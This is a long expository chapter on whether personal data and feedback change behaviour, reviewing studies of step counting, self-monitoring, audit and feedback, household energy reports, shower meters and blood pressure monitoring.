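People can blame a lack of time for not doing things they would not do anyway. One way to test this is to remove the constraint and see whether they act differently. If a relative sits with the office worker's father in the evenings for two months and she starts to walk then, caring for him was holding her back. If she stays in, there was another obstacle, which may be that she does not want to walk, has an old habit to break or lives on a road without a pavement. A constraint can be real even if removing it changes nothing, because another one may be enough to prevent the action.

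Mercer and colleagues describe a programme for new mothers that gave those without a computer either a computer or internet access. These women still logged on less than women who already owned a computer. Providing access was evidently not enough, but that does not show that the women were uninterested. In a Japanese trial that combined activity tracking with financial rewards, low-income participants ended up walking less than when they started. The rewards gave them another reason to walk but no extra time, so the trial did not really remove a constraint. A programme in India that supplied cooking utensils along with advice improved people's diets at all income levels, though how much the utensils contributed is unknown.

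A trial could test the fifth link directly by assigning night workers at random to four groups. One would receive sleep data, another free childcare, another both, and the last neither. If constraints explain why data fail, data should increase sleep among workers with childcare and do little for the rest. This needs a large trial, because the researchers have to compare two differences with each other, which doubles the number of people required in each group to roughly

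32 ÷ *d*².

Researchers would need 800 people in each of four groups, or 3,200 in all, to detect an effect of seeing one's own data on behaviour that is 0.2 standard deviations larger with childcare than without it.

One person's tracker data may already contain a small test of this kind. Suppose the office worker's father spent two weeks in April at her brother's house. A walk every evening would have raised her average by 2,000 steps a day. Given her usual daily variation of 3,000 steps, comparing those 14 free days with 150 ordinary ones would let her distinguish a rise of about 1,640 or more from chance. If her average rose by that much, she has good evidence that she needs help with her father more than she needs another chart. If it stayed at 5,000, looking after him is probably not the main reason she stays in.

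## How feedback changes behaviour, and when it backfires

Suppose the office worker's brother starts looking after their father in the evenings, so she is free to walk after dinner. Her wristband still shows her a number every day. Whether seeing it leads her to walk more depends on what she compares it with and what it makes her think about.

### Standard, reading, comparison, adjustment

William Powers set out control theory in 1973, and the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier developed it in the early 1980s. The theory treats behaviour as a loop, like a thermostat's. A thermostat set to 20 degrees (the standard) measures the room at 18 (the reading), compares the two, turns on the heating (the adjustment), and then measures the room again. A dieter who aims to lose 2 pounds a week can do much the same. If she weighs herself and has lost only 1, she knows she needs to eat less,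 and next week's weighing will show whether she has done enough.

Harkin and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which female dieters tasted chocolates and ate as many as they needed to judge them. Some left their wrappers on the table, while others dropped them into a bin already half full of wrappers. The women with the wrappers in front of them ate fewer chocolates, presumably because they could see how many they had eaten. In another study, people who had kept weight off tended to weigh themselves and to have a clear limit on weight gain, such as 10 pounds, at which they would act.

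Feedback reveals a gap only if the person holds a standard to compare it with. The office worker's app suggests 10,000 steps a day, but that is her standard only if she adopts it. If she thinks of it as the manufacturer's number, she won't see a reading of 5,000 as falling short. Even if she adopts it, she can close the gap without walking more, by lowering her goal, deciding that the wristband is wrong or giving up on the goal.

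A toy model with invented numbers shows what the loop can achieve against an old habit. A colleague of the office worker habitually walks 6,000 steps a day, and she has made 10,000 her goal. Each day, her step count moves 10% of the way towards the goal and 30% of the way back towards her habit. If she walks *x* steps today, tomorrow she will walk

*x* + 0.1 × (10,000 − *x*) + 0.3 × (6,000 − *x*).

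Starting from 6,000, she walks 6,400 steps the next day, then 6,640, then 6,784, and she settles at 7,000. At that level, the goal adds 300 steps a day and the habit removes 300. If the wristband breaks and she stops comparing herself with the goal, only the habit is left. She walks 6,700 steps the next day and is below 6,100 within a week. A trial that measured her after a month with the wristband would show a gain of 1,000 steps, but a follow-up a month after it broke would show almost none.

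If she had never adopted the goal, the first pull would be missing and she would have stayed at 6,000 steps, however accurate her wristband was. The model is too simple in other ways, though. It predicts that a goal of 20,000 steps would raise her to 9,500, but she would probably abandon a goal so far out of reach. In the model, her habit also stays fixed, but months at 7,000 steps might raise her habitual level to 6,500, and she would then keep half her gain after the wristband broke.

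People may also respond to how quickly they are closing the gap between themselves and a goal. Carver and Scheier argued that a dieter who still has a long way to go may feel encouraged if she lost 4 pounds last week. Harkin and colleagues found only three suitable studies that asked people to track their rate of progress.

### Asking people to monitor their progress

The strongest evidence that monitoring personal data can change behaviour comes from a meta-analysis by Harkin and colleagues of 138 studies with 19,951 participants. In each study, researchers randomly assigned some people to a programme that encouraged them to monitor their progress towards a goal. The programmes increased how often people monitored their progress by 1.98 standard deviations and improved goal attainment by 0.40 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.48). If people's daily steps have a standard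 deviation of 2,500, as in earlier examples, the improvement in goal attainment is equivalent to 1,000 extra steps a day.

The effect was larger when researchers measured goal attainment objectively (0.44) than when participants reported it themselves (0.34), so flattering self-reports do not explain this result. The programmes worked especially well for physical activity (0.59) and less well for weight (0.30) and diet (0.23). Longer programmes worked about as well as shorter ones. In the 21 studies with enough data to check, the increase in monitoring statistically accounted for part of the improvement, as control theory predicts.

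The effect of monitoring differed greatly depending on whether programmes asked people to track a behaviour, such as snacking, or an outcome, such as weight.

| What people monitored | Effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval) | Effect on outcomes (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Their behaviour | 0.79 (0.50 to 1.07) | 0.14 (−0.18 to 0.46) |
| The outcome | 0.17 (−0.01 to 0.36) | 0.62 (0.26 to 0.98) |

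Someone who counts snacks may eat fewer of them but have larger dinners, so her weight stays the same. If she tracks her weight instead, she can eat less at dinner, walk to work or give up beer, and she may lose weight without changing any single behaviour much. The office worker's wristband therefore seems well suited to getting her to walk more, but bathroom scales might be more useful if her real goal is to lose weight.

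Programmes also worked better when other people saw the results. The effect was 0.55 when people monitored themselves in public (for example, by weighing themselves at a weight-loss class), 0.47 when they did it in private but reported the result to someone, and 0.19 when they kept the result to themselves. People who physically recorded their results, for example in a diary, also did better (0.43) than people who did not (0.29). Harkin and colleagues suggest that a written record is harder to forget or ignore, and that writing it may strengthen people's commitment to the goal. It is unclear whether a wristband that records data automatically has the same benefits.

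The office worker keeps her step count to herself, so the figure of 0.19, or about 475 steps a day, is probably the best guide to what she could expect. It is only a rough guide, because the studies of private monitoring may have differed from the others in many ways besides privacy.

### What the monitoring studies leave open

People in these studies often already had a goal. More than a third of the studies concerned weight loss, and people who join a weight-loss study usually want to lose weight. The researchers also asked participants to monitor themselves, which nobody has asked the office worker to do. So the review is good evidence that monitoring helps people who have a goal, but not that seeing data gives a goal to people who lack one.

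Programmes also often combined monitoring with other techniques. One 16-week diet and exercise programme used activity diaries alongside 14 other techniques. Programmes had larger effects when they added goal setting, plans for action or immediate feedback on behaviour. This may explain why programmes that monitored blood sugar did so well on average (0.51), while a year of daily testing made almost no difference in the MONITOR trial, where one group saw only the readings on their meters.

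Researchers rarely measured how often control groups monitored themselves, so Harkin and colleagues had to assume that people who had not been asked to do so never did. Some of them surely weighed themselves occasionally. The assumption may exaggerate the increase in monitoring, and it makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from monitoring, but it does not affect the figure of 0.40.

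Unpublished failures could have inflated that figure. Small studies reported suspiciously good results, and a standard correction for an estimated 31 missing results reduced the effect to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues argue that this correction can be too severe when studies differ as much as these did. When they used only the larger half of the studies, the effect was 0.33. These estimates correspond to about 475 to 825 extra steps a day, which is still a worthwhile gain.

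All but one of the 138 studies looked at health, and the exception looked at how people spent their time. The average is therefore weak evidence about spending or energy use. Even within health, monitoring sometimes did not help. Heart failure patients in one trial reported weighing themselves every day, as the researchers had advised, but their quality of life after a year was no better than that of patients who received usual care.

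### A good average with many failures

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that feedback almost always helps. Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), trace this belief to Edward Thorndike and R. B. Ammons. Thorndike thought that positive feedback works like a reward and negative feedback like a punishment, so both should improve performance. Ammons reviewed fifty years of research in 1956 and concluded that feedback increases both learning and motivation. But he treated the fact that people like getting feedback as evidence that it makes them perform better, and he left out results that contradicted his conclusion. For example, he cited a study of a mechanical device that showed students at once whether they had answered an exam question correctly. He reported that the device usually improved learning but omitted that it made students worse at learning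 Russian vocabulary.

Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), covers 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who did not. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, almost exactly the effect that Harkin's team later found for monitoring. But in more than a third of the comparisons, the people who received feedback did worse.

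An average this good can coexist with so many failures only if the effects vary enormously. If they follow a bell curve with an average of 0.41, and a third of them fall below zero, their standard deviation must be about

0.41 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.95,

because a third of a bell curve lies more than 0.43 standard deviations below its average. On such a curve, about a third of feedback programmes would improve performance by 0.8 or more, which is a large benefit, and about a quarter would lower it by 0.2 or more.

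Chance produces some negative results even when feedback works, but not this many. The 607 comparisons contain 23,663 observations, or about 39 each. With roughly 20 people in each group, the typical error in a standardised effect is about 0.32. If feedback always had a true effect of 0.41, only about 10% of the comparisons would come out negative. After removing this much chance variation from the curve, nearly a third of the true effects are still below zero. The calculation is rough because the comparisons varied in size and some people may have contributed several observations. But Kluger and DeNisi also concluded that chance could not explain the failures.

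Each of these effects is a difference between groups, so we cannot conclude that feedback harms a third of the people who receive it.

### Thinking about the task or about oneself

Kluger and DeNisi found that, on average, telling people they had succeeded affected performance no differently from telling them they had failed. They suggest that people react to feedback in two ways at once. The further someone exceeds a standard, the more pleasant the feedback feels and the more her mind wanders. The further her result is from the standard in either direction, the more alert she becomes and the more she thinks about the task. These reactions could affect performance in opposite ways.

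Kluger and DeNisi propose a different explanation, which they call feedback intervention theory. They start from control theory, in which people act on gaps between feedback and a standard. They add that people can attend to only a few gaps at a time, and that feedback changes which ones. It may direct attention to the task, its details or the self. Thinking about themselves uses up attention that people need for the task and can stir up emotions that interfere with it.

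If the office worker's app shows her the message "You sat from half past seven until ten," she may think about what she could do at half past seven. If the message is "You are one of our least active users," she may instead think about what kind of person she is and spend the evening feeling bad about it.

The best support for the theory is that praise and destructive criticism both made feedback less effective. This makes sense if both lead people to think about themselves, but it would be odd if people simply responded well to encouragement and badly to criticism.

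Feedback also worked better on simple or familiar tasks than on complex or unfamiliar ones, so the people who most need it may benefit least. On a simple task, people have attention to spare, and thinking about themselves may even spur them on, as an audience does. An audience may affect different parts of a task differently. In an unpublished 1996 study by B. Kairi, participants had to pick out one of three lights and press a key. When an experimenter sat next to them, they moved their hands faster but seemed to take slightly longer to start moving, although the delay could have been chance.

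This distinction may reconcile the theory with the finding that monitoring works better in public. Weighing oneself in front of a class surely makes people think about themselves, which the theory says should do harm, but stepping on the scales is easy, and so is walking. An audience might therefore encourage the office worker to walk but put off someone still learning to adjust her insulin. However, complexity does not always predict failure. Managing diabetes is complicated, yet programmes that monitored blood sugar were among the more successful in Harkin's review.

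The theory has several weaknesses. Kluger and DeNisi inferred what people were thinking about from the kind of feedback they received, so praise might have weakened feedback for some other reason, such as people taking it as a sign that they could stop trying. They also compared studies that differed in other ways, and researchers may have used praise more often on tasks where feedback does little anyway. Thinking about oneself is supposed to harm performance on complex tasks and help on simple ones, so the theory can explain almost any result unless researchers decide in advance how complex a task is. Kluger and DeNisi admit that they cannot say which features of a task matter, or why feedback on playing tennis should work differently from feedback on managing employees.

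Feedback can affect how well people do something or how often they do it. Much of the interest in feedback concerns grades and appraisals at work, where the question is how well people do tasks they have to do anyway. An office worker who tracks her steps with a wristband already knows how to walk, and her aim is to walk more. Seeing her step count is unlikely to make her walk worse, but it could make her think about her failings and stop wearing the wristband.

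Kluger and DeNisi advise giving feedback only together with goals, because feedback about an agreed goal is more likely to keep people thinking about the task. They also advise testing whether a feedback programme works instead of assuming it does.

### Feedback to health professionals

Health services have tested feedback more than almost anyone. In audit and feedback, someone measures how often doctors or nurses follow a professional standard, for example on prescribing antibiotics, and shows them the results. Trials of this method are a favourable case for control theory because the standard already exists, the recipients have a professional duty to care about it, and they can often close the gap by writing a different prescription.

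Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Audit and feedback*, reviewed 292 randomised trials for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. The median increase in the share of patients receiving recommended care was 2.7 percentage points, enough to raise the number from 600 in 1,000 to 627. The middle half of the results ran from no improvement to 8.6 points, so in about a quarter of cases feedback made no difference or made things worse. A weighted average gave a larger improvement of 6.2 points, probably in part because a few programmes did very well. The 2026 version of the review has the same figures, which come from trials published by June 2020.

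Each new edition of the review has found a smaller median improvement. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* (2014) reports 7 points for the 2003 edition, and *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports 4.3 points for a later edition with 140 trials. Perhaps doctors now start closer to the standards and have less room to improve, or perhaps early trials exaggerated the benefit. Some of the fall may also come from a change of method, because Ivers and colleagues extracted the data again for the latest edition.

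The reviewers compared programmes with different features to find out which worked better. Ivers and colleagues found larger improvements when:

- recipients saw their own results instead of their team's;
- the feedback compared them with top performers or a benchmark;
- it came through a respected colleague they already knew;
- they could discuss it, and did not just read or listen to it;
- it came with a plan for improvement and help in acting on it.

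Comparing doctors with the average of all their peers had no clear benefit. One explanation, from control theory, is that roughly half of all doctors are better than average and so see no gap to close, whereas a comparison with the top performers would show almost every doctor a gap.

The latest edition links repeated feedback to smaller effects, contrary to earlier reviews and to what the reviewers expected. The edition with 140 trials had linked it to larger ones. People may stop paying attention to a report that arrives every month. Or health services may send repeated reports about problems that are hard to fix, in which case the repetition does not cause the smaller effects. Comparisons between trials cannot show which explanation is right, and the reversal is a reason not to rely too heavily on the other features in the list.

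These trials also do not isolate the effect of data. More than half of the groups in them also received education, 15% received reminders, and each group received an average of about five behaviour change techniques. Programmes with more of these extras tended to achieve more. If people with a professional standard, personal results and extra help typically improve by less than 3 points, a step count alone seems unlikely to change the office worker's evenings much.

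### When counting spoils the fun

Feedback can also work at first and then backfire. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes six experiments that Jordan Etkin, a marketing professor there, published in 2016. In the first, 105 students coloured in simple shapes for ten minutes. Those who heard a running count of their finished shapes coloured more, but they enjoyed it less and were less creative.

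In the first of two experiments on walking, Etkin offered some of her 95 student participants a pedometer for the day, and all but four accepted. She asked them to check it regularly. Other students wore a pedometer with its display taped shut, supposedly to test how comfortable it was. Those who could see their steps walked further but enjoyed walking less, although they had chosen to wear the pedometer. Etkin then repeated the experiment with 100 people and told some to check their steps only if they wanted to. Even so, 71% of these people said they had checked regularly. People who could see their steps again walked further and enjoyed it less. They also said walking felt more like work, and they were less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

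These two experiments come close to isolating the effect of seeing one's data, since everyone wore a pedometer but only some could read it. They are evidence that data alone can get people to walk more, at least for a day. The comparison is imperfect because people who accept a pedometer to count their steps may decide they should walk more, while people who test one for comfort have no reason to.

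The other three experiments used reading. Etkin asked 310 people to read for eight minutes and showed some of them how many pages they had read. Seeing the number made reading less enjoyable, except for people who already thought of it as work because they had first been told it was useful and educational.

In the next experiment, 236 people read for eight minutes, some with a page count, and then for two more without one. Those who had seen the count read less in the last two minutes than those who had not. Etkin also asked some participants to remember an eight-digit number while they read, and these participants read less but enjoyed it just as much, so distraction alone does not explain why counting makes reading less fun. In the final experiment, 66 people read for eight minutes, and half could check their progress by moving a cursor to the corner of the screen. Those who could check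 read more pages in that time but were less likely to carry on afterwards.

Etkin, quoted in Augustin's *Consequences of Measuring*, explains that measurement draws people's attention to output, which can make an enjoyable activity feel like work. This differs from the harm that Kluger and DeNisi describe, because Etkin's participants were thinking about the task and got more of it done. But they enjoyed it less and were less inclined to continue.

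The toy model can include this effect. Suppose months of counting make walking less enjoyable for the office worker's colleague, so her habitual level falls from 6,000 steps to 5,500. While she wears the wristband, she settles at 6,625 steps, still more than she used to walk. When it breaks, she drifts down to 5,500, less than she walked before she bought it. A trial that ended while she was wearing it would count her as a success.

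Etkin's experiments lasted between a few minutes and a day, so we can't tell from them whether this happens over months. People may get used to being measured. The drop in reading also came straight after the counting stopped, when participants may simply have felt they had done enough.

The office worker risks little by wearing the wristband on her weekday evening walks, because she takes them for her health and already thinks of them as a chore. But she enjoys her long Sunday walks and takes them without prompting, so she might do better to leave the wristband at home for those.

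## Household energy and water: a large-scale test of feedback

Electricity companies already have a meter in every home, while most tracker trials have to hand out devices before they can measure anything, and Etkin's walkers wore their pedometers for only a day. The companies can send letters to some customers and not others, and researchers can then compare the two groups' electricity use for years without relying on customers' estimates of their savings. Customers who get no letter still get ordinary bills, so these trials test the effect of giving people more data than they already have.

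### Letters that compare neighbours

The American company Opower sends "home energy reports" on behalf of electricity companies. Each letter compares a household's recent electricity use with that of 100 similar homes nearby and with its own past use, and gives a few tips. In *Social norms and energy conservation*, Allcott (2011) analysed randomised trials with 600,000 households and found an average saving of 2.0%. He calculated that a short-run price rise of 11 to 20% would have had the same effect. According to *Opower*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, the households were customers of twelve companies and all lived in single-family homes.

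A household that uses 30 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day would save 0.6 kWh, as much as a 60-watt incandescent bulb uses in ten hours. At 10 cents per kWh, that is about $22 a year.

Detecting an effect this small takes a very large trial. At the three sites studied in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014), households' daily use had a standard deviation of about 15 kWh, so a saving of 0.6 kWh is a standardised effect of only 0.04. By the formula 16 ÷ *d*², a trial would need 10,000 households in each group, or fewer if the analysis adjusted for each household's previous use. A standardised effect of 0.04 on the office worker's steps would be about 100 steps a day.

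### What happened when the letters stopped

Allcott and Rogers followed 234,000 households in Opower's three longest-running programmes. After about two years, Opower stopped the letters for a randomly chosen part of the group and kept sending them to the rest.

One of the three companies recorded electricity use every day, which let the researchers see how households responded to each letter. Within about ten days of the first letter, households were using 0.3 to 0.4 kWh less a day. Among those who received a letter every three months, about half of this saving was gone after two months, and the next letter prompted another drop. In an earlier working paper on 80,000 Minnesota households, Allcott (2009) had also found that savings faded between quarterly letters. After the first four letters, the drop following each new letter was less than a fifth of its original size, but the underlying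 saving had grown, to about 3% of electricity use by the second year.

After the letters stopped, households' savings shrank by only 10 to 20% a year, four to eight times more slowly than they had between the early letters. Households that kept receiving letters saved 50 to 60% more than those whose letters stopped, so people were still responding even after two years.

Households' energy savings faded quickly after their first letters but far more slowly after two years of letters, so by then something other than attention must have changed. At one site, 48 in every 1,000 households that got letters joined the electricity company's schemes for improvements such as insulation or new refrigerators, compared with 44 in every 1,000 that got no letters. This difference explained only a small share of the saving. Allcott and Rogers infer that the rest came from new habits and from small purchases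 that the records would miss.

Some of these lasting savings may not require a lasting change in behaviour. If a letter prompts a household to buy an efficient light bulb, the bulb keeps saving electricity even if the household forgets the letter. Few one-off changes keep people walking more without continued effort, which is one reason to expect gains from a step counter to fade faster.

### Smaller savings in better studies

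Older studies of energy feedback reported much larger savings. *Information strategies and energy conservation behavior* (Delmas, Fischlein and Asensio, 2013) combined 156 trials from 1975 to 2012 that gave households feedback, advice or financial incentives. The average saving was 7.4%, but it was only 1.99% across the 22 results from studies that had a control group and accounted for weather and differences between households. The 75 results that the reviewers classed as lacking such controls averaged 9.57%.

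A weak study design can make feedback appear to save a lot of energy. Suppose a household uses 40 kWh a day in January, when the feedback begins, and 30 kWh in April. Comparing only those two months would suggest that feedback cut use by 25%, although the warmer weather might account for the whole drop. A control group goes through the same change of season, so comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of the feedback from that of the weather.

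Some of the difference may be real, though. Many early studies were small, and their volunteers had a lot of contact with the researchers. Delmas and colleagues found that home audits and in-person advice saved more than most other methods, so early participants may have responded to the visits as much as to the data.

Early results encouraged many countries to install smart meters, which record electricity use automatically and can show it on a web page or a small display in the home. The savings from these displays have since shrunk. McKerracher and Torriti (2013) pooled 33 trials and found an average saving of 2.6% in the best studies and 8.2% in the weakest, which relied on small groups of volunteers. *Overcoming Salience Bias* (Tiefenbeck, Goette and colleagues, 2018) puts the savings in recent smart-meter trials at 2 to 5% and cites a review that called the savings from displays "insubstantial".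 Letters about water use reduced it by 0 to 5%.

A display that shows only a home's total use leaves people to work out what is causing it. If the figure jumps while someone is cooking, the cause may be the oven, the kettle or a shower running upstairs.

### A display in the shower

Tiefenbeck and colleagues tested feedback on one activity while people were doing it. They recruited 697 Swiss households and fitted a small meter below the showerhead's handle, where the bather could read how much water and energy the shower had used so far. A typical shower lasted less than five minutes but used 45 litres of water and 2.6 kWh of energy to heat it, more than the average Swiss household uses for lighting in two days.

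Over two months, the display reduced the energy used per shower by about 22%. This saved an average household 1.2 kWh a day, or 5% of its total energy use, and 20 litres of water a day. In an earlier smart-meter trial with the same pool of households, feedback on total electricity use had saved 0.2 kWh a day. Feedback on showering alone therefore saved about six times as much energy. The difference in money saved would probably be smaller, because electricity usually costs more per kWh than heat from gas or oil.

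People began using less water in the first shower where they saw the figures, and the effect did not fade during the trial. They saved water mostly by taking shorter showers rather than reducing the flow. They also became better at estimating how much water they used, an improvement that studies of feedback on total use had not found.

These households had volunteered for one energy study and then for another, so they may have been unusually willing to save. Researchers later fitted the same meters in 265 rooms at six Swiss hotels, whose guests had not signed up for a study and did not pay for their hot water. In randomly chosen rooms, the display showed only the temperature. Guests who could see their consumption used 11.4% less energy per shower than the others, a saving of 0.215 kWh (95% confidence interval roughly 0.13 to 0.30).

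This is about half the percentage saved at home, but the guests also had less to cut. Without feedback they used 1.88 kWh per shower, 0.74 kWh less than people at home. In the household trial, each extra kWh of normal use went with an extra saving of 0.32 kWh, so the lower starting point should reduce the saving by

0.74 × 0.32 ≈ 0.24 kWh.

The households saved 0.46 kWh in their first three showers with the display, the fairest comparison with a short hotel stay. Subtracting 0.24 kWh leaves 0.22 kWh, almost exactly what the guests saved. By this rough calculation, volunteering made little difference.

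Besides plain data, the display in both trials showed a grade from A to G for each shower and a polar bear on an ice floe that melted as energy use rose. Hotel guests may also have taken the meter as a sign that management was paying attention. Thorsten Staake, who worked on both trials, co-founded the company that makes the meters, although he did not analyse the hotel data.

### Knowledge without attention

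A trial with German students used a plainer display. For *Complementarities in Behavioral Interventions*, Fang, Goette and colleagues (2020) recruited 351 students in Bonn and Cologne who had their own bathrooms and paid a flat fee for energy and water, so using less saved them no money. One group had a live display of their water use, with no figures for energy or carbon emissions. A second received emailed reports on the water, energy and emissions of their past showers. A third had both, and a fourth had neither.

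The live display alone reduced energy use by 17 to 18%, and the effect remained stable throughout the three-month trial. The emailed reports alone had no detectable effect. When students had both, the saving was more than 50% larger than with the display alone.

The students who had only the display are one of the clearest examples of data alone changing behaviour. They saw a count of litres but had no target, advice or bill. Those who had only the reports received more information about the same activity and apparently learned from it, but did not change their behaviour.

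Fang and colleagues explain this with a model in which people act on only part of the harm that their energy use does. One factor, *b*₁, reflects how much of the harm they know about, and another, *b*₂, how much attention they pay to it at the time. The harm they act on is

*b*₁ × *b*₂ × actual harm.

Suppose a student knows about 30% of the harm and gives it 20% of her attention. She then acts as if the harm were 6% of its real size. Full knowledge alone would raise this to 20%, full attention alone to 30%, and both together to 100%. As with the five links, improving one factor achieves little while another is close to zero. A report that fails by itself may therefore still be useful to someone who has a display.

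### Why feedback during the act may work better

A letter about last month's electricity can only affect what people do later. They have to decide which of dozens of activities to change, then remember that decision when they next switch something on. Tiefenbeck and colleagues suspect that letters lose much of their effect at this stage, because people put off their good resolutions or relapse. A bather watching the display in the shower sees the number rise, knows exactly what is causing it, and can turn a tap within seconds, without having to remember an earlier decision.

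Leaving a warm shower means giving up an immediate pleasure, which should be hard for a present-biased person. So many people did it anyway, which suggests that the last minute was worth little to them. Tiefenbeck and colleagues favour this explanation and point out that the heaviest-using fifth saved 1.47 kWh per shower, almost three times the average. They attribute much of heavy users' extra use to inattention rather than a strong preference for long showers. But heavy users also have more to cut, so their larger savings do not prove that they had been inattentive.

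Immediate feedback does not always override a habit, as the study of cinemagoers eating stale popcorn showed, but someone in the shower has little to look at besides the display.

### Displays and higher prices

Telling households how much money they could save has not worked well. In some of the analyses by Delmas and colleagues, studies that provided this information found smaller energy savings than studies that did not, though the difference disappeared once the reviewers accounted for the other methods the studies used. The likely reason is that the sums are small. A 5% saving on an average American electricity bill of $110 a month is about $5.50.

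Data may have more effect when the price changes. In *Knowledge Is (Less) Power*, Jessoe and Rapson (2014) studied temporary price rises at an American electricity company in a trial with 437 households (J-PAL, *Information and Price Variations to Reduce Residential Energy Use*). Households that faced only the higher price reduced their use by 0 to 7%, depending on how much notice they had. Those that also had a display reduced theirs by 8 to 22% (Jessoe and Rapson, 2012 version of the paper).

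If displays alone save 2 to 5%, as in other trials, adding that to the effect of the price would give a saving of 2 to 12%. The actual savings were larger, which suggests the display made the price rise more effective. The comparison is rough, because the other trials measured ordinary days. Jessoe and Rapson checked whether the display had merely made people more aware of the price, and concluded that it had not. They think people learned how much electricity different activities used.

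Suppose a family knows that electricity will be expensive this afternoon, so they turn off the lights but run the tumble dryer as usual. They want to save but don't realise that the dryer matters far more, which a display would show them. At the ordinary price, they might not have found that information worth acting on. Households with displays also kept saving after the price returned to normal, perhaps because they had formed new habits.

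### Learning that one uses less than average

When households are compared with their neighbours, about half learn that they use less than average. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) tested how these households respond in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*. They read the electricity meters of 287 households in San Marcos, California, and hung a message on each door giving the household's own use, the neighbourhood average and energy-saving tips. For half of the households, they also drew a smiling face if use was below average or a sad face if it was above.

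| Household and message | Daily use before | Daily use after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average, comparison only | 21.47 kWh | 20.25 kWh | −1.22 |
| Above average, comparison and sad face | 20.63 kWh | 18.91 kWh | −1.72 |
| Below average, comparison only | 10.38 kWh | 11.27 kWh | +0.89 |
| Below average, comparison and smiling face | 10.34 kWh | 10.58 kWh | +0.24 |

Low users who saw only the comparison used significantly more electricity afterwards, which Schultz and colleagues call a boomerang effect. If people treat average use as normal, those below it may feel free to use more. Low users who also received a smiling face, which signalled that others approved of low use, did not significantly increase their use.

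Every household in the experiment received a comparison, so part of the rise among low users may have had another cause. The researchers classed households by their use over two weeks. A family that was away for one of those weeks would look frugal, then use more once it came home. This should affect low users with and without the smiling face equally, so the difference between the two groups is a better test of the face's effect. That difference was 0.65 kWh in the first week, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 1.5, so chance could explain it. Over the next three weeks it was 0.88 kWh, just large enough to be statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons affect high and low users differently, but weaker evidence that a smiling face keeps low users from increasing their use.

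The much larger Opower trials cannot settle this, because Opower's letters combined the comparison with a message of approval from the start. Two entrepreneurs built the company on the experiment by Schultz and colleagues, according to the researchers' 2018 retrospective. In later trials, heavy users also saved the most. But when Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn (2013) reanalysed Opower data, they found a different kind of backfire, in which some politically conservative households with above-average use increased it after receiving the letters. These households neither gave to environmental groups nor paid extra for renewable energy. They may have wanted to distance themselves from the people they thought the letters held up as an example.

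### Whether timing or detail matters more

Shower meters differ from home energy reports in two ways, since their feedback is immediate and specific to one activity. The other trials help separate the effects of these two differences.

| Feedback | Timing | What it covers | Typical saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home energy reports | Weeks later | All electricity in the home | About 2% of electricity |
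| Household displays and web pages | Immediate or soon after | All electricity in the home | 2 to 5% of electricity |
| Emailed shower reports | After the shower | Showers only | None detected |
| Shower meters | During the shower | The current shower | 11 to 22% of shower energy |

Feedback achieved little when it was only immediate or only detailed. The students' trial gives the best evidence that timing matters, because it compared live and delayed feedback on the same activity. The evidence that detail matters is less direct. Tiefenbeck and colleagues mention a trial in which households saved 8% of their electricity after seeing their use broken down by appliance, but the households also received information about health and the environment, which could account for some of the saving.

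The long-term evidence comes almost entirely from the letters, which have the smaller effect. Nobody knows whether people would still take shorter showers after five years with a meter, or how long they would continue to if it were removed.

The office worker's step count is up to date whenever she looks, but it adds up all her steps since midnight, much like the total on a household display. A timer visible from the sofa that counted the minutes since she sat down would be closer to the shower meter, although going out for a walk would still take more effort than turning off a tap.

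## What goals, coaching, prompts and payments add to data

Walking more takes daily effort, so most programmes for people like the office worker add a goal, a coach, reminders or rewards to the step count. Researchers need to compare people who have the same data but different amounts of help to learn what each addition contributes.

### Blood pressure readings with and without support

Many people with high blood pressure measure it at home. For *Self-monitoring of blood pressure in hypertension*, Tucker, Sheppard and colleagues (2017) obtained the original records of 10,487 patients from 25 randomised trials, which let them analyse every trial in the same way. Each trial compared self-monitoring with usual care. The amount of support that came with the monitor varied, and the researchers agreed on four levels of support before they saw the results. *Connected Health in Hypertension Management*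 describes these as minimal contact, automated feedback, an active programme (such as education) and substantial personal support.

After a year, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) was 3.2 mmHg lower on average in patients who monitored themselves. The benefit came almost entirely from trials with more support. The two middle rows of the table are rough averages of the separate results that Tucker and colleagues give for pairs of support levels.

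| Support that came with the monitor | Systolic pressure after a year, compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| None (level 1) | 1.0 mmHg lower (95% confidence interval 3.3 lower to 1.2 higher) |
| None or automated feedback (levels 1 and 2 together) | About 1.0 mmHg lower |
| An active programme or personal support (levels 3 and 4 together) | About 5.3 mmHg lower |
| Personal support throughout (level 4) | 6.1 mmHg lower (9.0 to 3.2 lower) |

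Automated feedback seems to have added little. Blood pressure improved mostly when programmes included education, changes to medication or regular contact with a professional. Patients who only monitored themselves were as likely as those in usual care to have uncontrolled blood pressure, while those with personal support were less than half as likely. Earlier research suggests that a fall of 6 mmHg would prevent more than a fifth of strokes.

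The support may have worked mainly by getting the data to someone who could act on them, rather than by changing the patients' own behaviour. A retired teacher whose monitor shows 158 every morning would, by herself, have to decide that this is too high, get an appointment and persuade a doctor to increase her dose. A pharmacist who received her readings could arrange the change by telephone. In the 11 trials that recorded prescriptions, more changes in medication were associated with slightly larger falls in blood pressure. Tucker and colleagues had no data on whether patients ate better, exercised more or took their tablets more regularly.

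The trials at different levels of support also had different patients and targets, so support may not account for the whole difference between them. *Connected Health in Hypertension Management* cites an earlier review in which monitoring alone lowered systolic pressure by 3.9 mmHg at six months but had no clear effect at 12. That review also found 13 trials that directly compared more support with less, but the reviewers thought these trials were too weak to establish a difference. In a later review of programmes that sent patients' readings to a clinic, extra support lowered systolic pressure by a further 2.4 mmHg (confidence interval 0 to 4.9). Support probably helps, but by less than the table suggests.

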